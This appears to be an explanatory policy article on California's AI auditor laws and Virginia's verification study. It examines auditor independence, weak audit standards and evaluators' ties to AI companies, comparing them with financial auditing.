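The rules on the audit report are more demanding. The auditor must describe the faults it found and, where appropriate, suggest remedies. It must also list anything within the scope that it did not assess and any serious gaps in its access. A reader could then tell a thorough audit from a narrow one, but the act does not require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the auditee, or require either of them to publish it.

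An auditor may not examine its own work, such as a control it designed for the client. It also may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the auditee in the past 12 months. Staff may not seek a job with the auditee while working on the audit, but they can take one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year.

The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants must also register, but they can meet the act's rules on independence and reports by following their own profession's rules. Complaints against them go to the state's accountancy board.

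### Voluntary verification and Virginia's study

The companion law, SB 813, creates an optional higher status for auditors, and companies don't have to use auditors who hold it. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the act, the agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. They may charge a market rate to the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result.

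A company still has a reason to buy such an assessment, because if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier draft would have set up a state commission to write safety standards, but legislators removed that provision in August 2026.

Virginia's HB 797, as printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires a commission to study whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible. The commission must also study licensing only if it recommends such a framework. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates the act by describing it as directing the commission to recommend legislation to license auditors.

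### Which should come first, the auditors or the audits?

Supporters of the California laws argue that a state can't sensibly require audits until it knows who is fit to do them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis from July, lists earlier California bills that would have required independent audits of AI, none of which had become law with the requirement intact. It quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors needed standards, credentials and consequences for misconduct. The analysis treats this as the main obstacle to requiring audits and the new laws as a way to remove it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, chairs the committee, so the analysis is not neutral. Some supporters also sell audits, including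 Eticas and BABL AI, which explained its support in *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025).

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, opposed both bills. BSA (2025) complained that the field lacked "a robust framework for governing the professional conduct of AI auditors". A year later, BSA (2026) objected that California was starting to build such a framework before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit. Each objection is reasonable alone, but a legislature that accepted both could neither require audits nor write rules for auditors, because each step would have to wait for the other.

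The alliance's criticism of the details is stronger. SB 813 doesn't require minimum experience, accreditation by a recognised body or proof that an applicant's methods work. Customers and courts may still take a state designation as a sign of quality, despite the act's disclaimers. The alliance also fears that the clause on lawsuits will push companies into buying "voluntary" audits to protect themselves.

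The alliance would prefer companies to write impact assessments, in which they examine the likely harms of their own systems. These can catch problems early, as internal audits can, but they leave the company to judge itself. The alliance also wants California to rely on international standards bodies, which gather experts and work by consensus, though consensus may not produce a standard that works. Relying on these bodies would spare companies from conflicting state rules. The trade group TechNet is also concerned about such conflicts and points to separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut.

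### A standard that audits can meet and still miss its purpose

The audits of DNA software that Jin and colleagues studied followed a standard made in just this way. A standards board wrote it under the American National Standards Institute's requirements for openness, balance and consensus. The software gives its answer as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample) / (probability of the same evidence if the suspect did not).

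A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is a thousand times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as if the suspect did not. The result depends partly on the analyst, who estimates how many people's DNA is in the sample and enters the number. An audit that tests only the program can therefore miss errors that arise when people use it. The standard's drafters wanted laboratories to test the wider system, but the five audits mainly measured the software.

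Each laboratory has to audit the program itself before using it on real cases, partly to establish an "operational range", the kinds of sample on which the laboratory has shown that the program performs acceptably. In United States v. Ortiz and United States v. Johnston, federal courts excluded the program's results because the samples fell outside the laboratory's range. In United States v. Anderson, a court treated compliance with published standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

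An audit helps a court mainly by showing where the software stops being reliable. None of these five compliant audits did so, and they also left out details that an outside expert would need to check their conclusions. They show that the standard permits these omissions, although five reports are too few to show how most laboratories behave.

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify the minimum tests and who must carry them out. They also advise drafters to involve people other than the standard's future users, because those users tend to want flexibility. For DNA software, drafters might involve defence lawyers. Under AB 1405, registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, so a weak standard would weaken their audits. The working groups under SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The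 agency is supposed to consult consumer and labour groups "as appropriate", but the act doesn't guarantee them a place in the working groups.

### The comparison with financial auditing

Campaigners for AI audits often point to accountants. The Transparency Coalition argues that an accounting firm risks its reputation with every set of accounts it approves, and that one fraud can destroy the firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron.

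The Enron case also suggests that a good reputation does not guarantee a strict audit. Andersen had one of the best reputations in the business and approved Enron's accounts anyway. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so being strict could have lost Andersen both contracts. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

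In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress moved the main oversight of listed companies' auditors from the profession to a new board, rather than relying on auditors' reputations. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Few other laws are similar to California's.

| | Accounts of a listed US company | Covered AI audit in California |
|---|---|---|
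| Who pays | The company | Usually the company |
| Who appoints the auditor | A committee of independent directors | The act doesn't say |
| Other work for the same client | The law bans many services, such as bookkeeping | Allowed unless it would be likely to impair independence; no auditing of one's own work |
| Who sees the result | The public sees the auditor's opinion | The auditee |
| Liability | Investors can sue over a misleading opinion | The act creates no right to sue; the auditor can lose its registration |
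| Oversight | Regular inspections | The agency may investigate a complaint |

Companies also pay their own financial auditors, so payment by the auditee is a weak objection on its own. The difference lies in the safeguards around that payment. A company's managers can't simply replace a difficult financial auditor with a friendlier one, and investors who lose money have the motive and the right to sue. People harmed by a hiring program or a chatbot may never learn that an auditor approved it.

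Accountants also have detailed rules on what a correct set of accounts looks like, while an AI auditor often has to choose the measure. Even with these protections, the federal board's inspectors found in 2023 that in about 46 per cent of the financial audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

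Stopping auditees from paying their auditors directly is one way to weaken the link between payment and result. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the government fund evaluators or arrange a common pool of money, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Neither California law does this.

### Ties to AI companies and effective altruism

The people who test frontier models have close personal ties, which pooled money would not remove. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators METR sent to OpenAI in July 2026, came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder associated with effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it give priority to the risk of AI causing human extinction. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, later joined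 Anthropic.

These ties caused a public dispute in March 2024, when VentureBeat reported that some staff at NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. They feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and founded the organisation in which METR began. The government appointed him the next month, and Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described the institute's new leaders as the best in their fields.

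Undisclosed funding has done more concrete damage. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models, and had access to most of them. Epoch made this public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and that Epoch was keeping some back to check the scores.

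An evaluator with friends and former colleagues at an AI company may find it harder to report faults there, while one who strongly believes that AI is dangerous may see ambiguous evidence as alarming. Evaluators can reply that few people without such ties or beliefs have the skills, and that those most worried about AI have the best reason to look hard for faults. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It has also published results that made AI look less capable than expected, such as a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with the AI tools of the time.

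AB 1405 bars auditors from examining a company if money, a job or some "other interest or relationship" would likely make them less independent. The quoted phrase might cover a close friendship or a shared donor, but the act gives no examples. SB 813 requires designated organisations to report changes in funding that bear on their independence, but does not specifically mention friends or beliefs.
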